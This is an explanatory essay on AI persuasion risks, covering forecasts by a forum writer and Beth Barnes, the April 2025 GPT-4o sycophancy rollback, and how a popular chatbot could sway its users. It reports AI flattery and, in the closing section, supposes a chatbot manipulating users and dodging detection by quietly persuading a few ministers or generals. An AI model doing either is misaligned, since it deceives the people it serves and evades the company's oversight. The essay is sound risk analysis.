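AI persuasion might do harm even if no AI leads a movement or wants power. One forum writer predicted in 2020 that AI would improve the tools that political and religious groups use to spread their ideas, such as systems that test messages, choose what people read, or coach someone through a conversation. Groups with better tools would grow while the others shrank, leaving fewer and more dogmatic ideologies. Society would then become worse at noticing and solving its problems, including dangerous AI.

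The writer expected this to happen gradually, but small advantages can compound. If each believer passed an idea on to 10 per cent more people than before, the 25th round of retelling would produce about 11 times as many new believers. This assumes that there are always more people to convert and that no rival idea is spread with equally good tools. A commenter objected that writing and radio had become more truthful as more voices gained access to them. The writer was not reassured, because nearly everyone is already on social media.

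Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, developed a similar argument. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, doubted that strangers could easily change people's minds in short conversations, since evolution should have made us resistant to that. She thought friends and partners probably have much more influence but can't give their time to millions of people. An AI could. She estimated the chances that three kinds of persuasive AI would be feasible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

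| Kind of AI | What it could do to about half the people who used it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Become their most trusted source for a few days, although they knew it might be lying | 15% |
| Companion | Form an emotional bond over some months and influence their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Become the adviser they preferred to friends on questions they couldn't check, and filter their news | 30% |

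She called these numbers "very made-up". She also expected companies to train assistants on customers' reactions, which would reward the assistants for telling people what they wanted to hear. People might then become more certain of what they already believed, even if no one intended it. She thought the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems seeking power.

Both essays were forecasts, and events have only partly supported them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and blamed its reliance on short-term feedback. This closely matches what Barnes predicted, although users noticed within days. Users' attachment to GPT-4o fits her idea of an AI companion, but nobody has shown that companions change political opinions as much as a partner does. The 2020 essay predicted that AI would be much more persuasive if it tailored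 its arguments to each person, but in the experiment with 19 models, tailoring added less than half a point.

A commenter on Barnes's essay thought it focused too much on exotic possibilities, and described a more ordinary scenario that would still be dangerous. By 2026, AI has made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any charming chatbots. Nobody seems to have measured either change across a whole country, so it is hard to know how closely the real world resembles the scenario. Experiments on single conversations can't settle the question, because the damage would come from years of small influences on people who also influence one another.

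### An adviser with hundreds of millions of users

Earlier leaders had to build or capture a way of reaching people. Hitler had no access to radio until he became chancellor, and Lenin relied on pamphlets and party newspapers. A popular chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users, who come to it voluntarily, tell it about their problems and ask what to do. If it tried to influence them, it would start with a good deal of their trust.

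However, a chatbot talks to people one at a time. Listeners to RTLM in Rwanda knew that their neighbours could hear it too, but a chatbot's user doesn't know what it has told anyone else. It could claim that thousands of others were ready to act, but the user would have no way to check. This makes it better suited to persuasion than to coordination, unless it also introduces people to one another, as the agents in California did.

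People's trust in a chatbot may also be limited to the subjects they have tested it on. Those who rely on it for recipes and tax forms might be surprised if it told them to join an uprising. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's advice less as they discovered that it was often wrong. The company that runs the chatbot can inspect and retrain it, and customers can switch to a rival.

A large campaign, like a large plot among copies of an AI, would be harder to hide than a small one, because any user the AI approached might notice something wrong and report it. An AI trying to avoid detection would therefore do better to approach a few powerful people than to address everyone. Its users presumably include ministers, generals and company directors, and if it persuaded one who already commanded an organisation, it would not have to organise the public.
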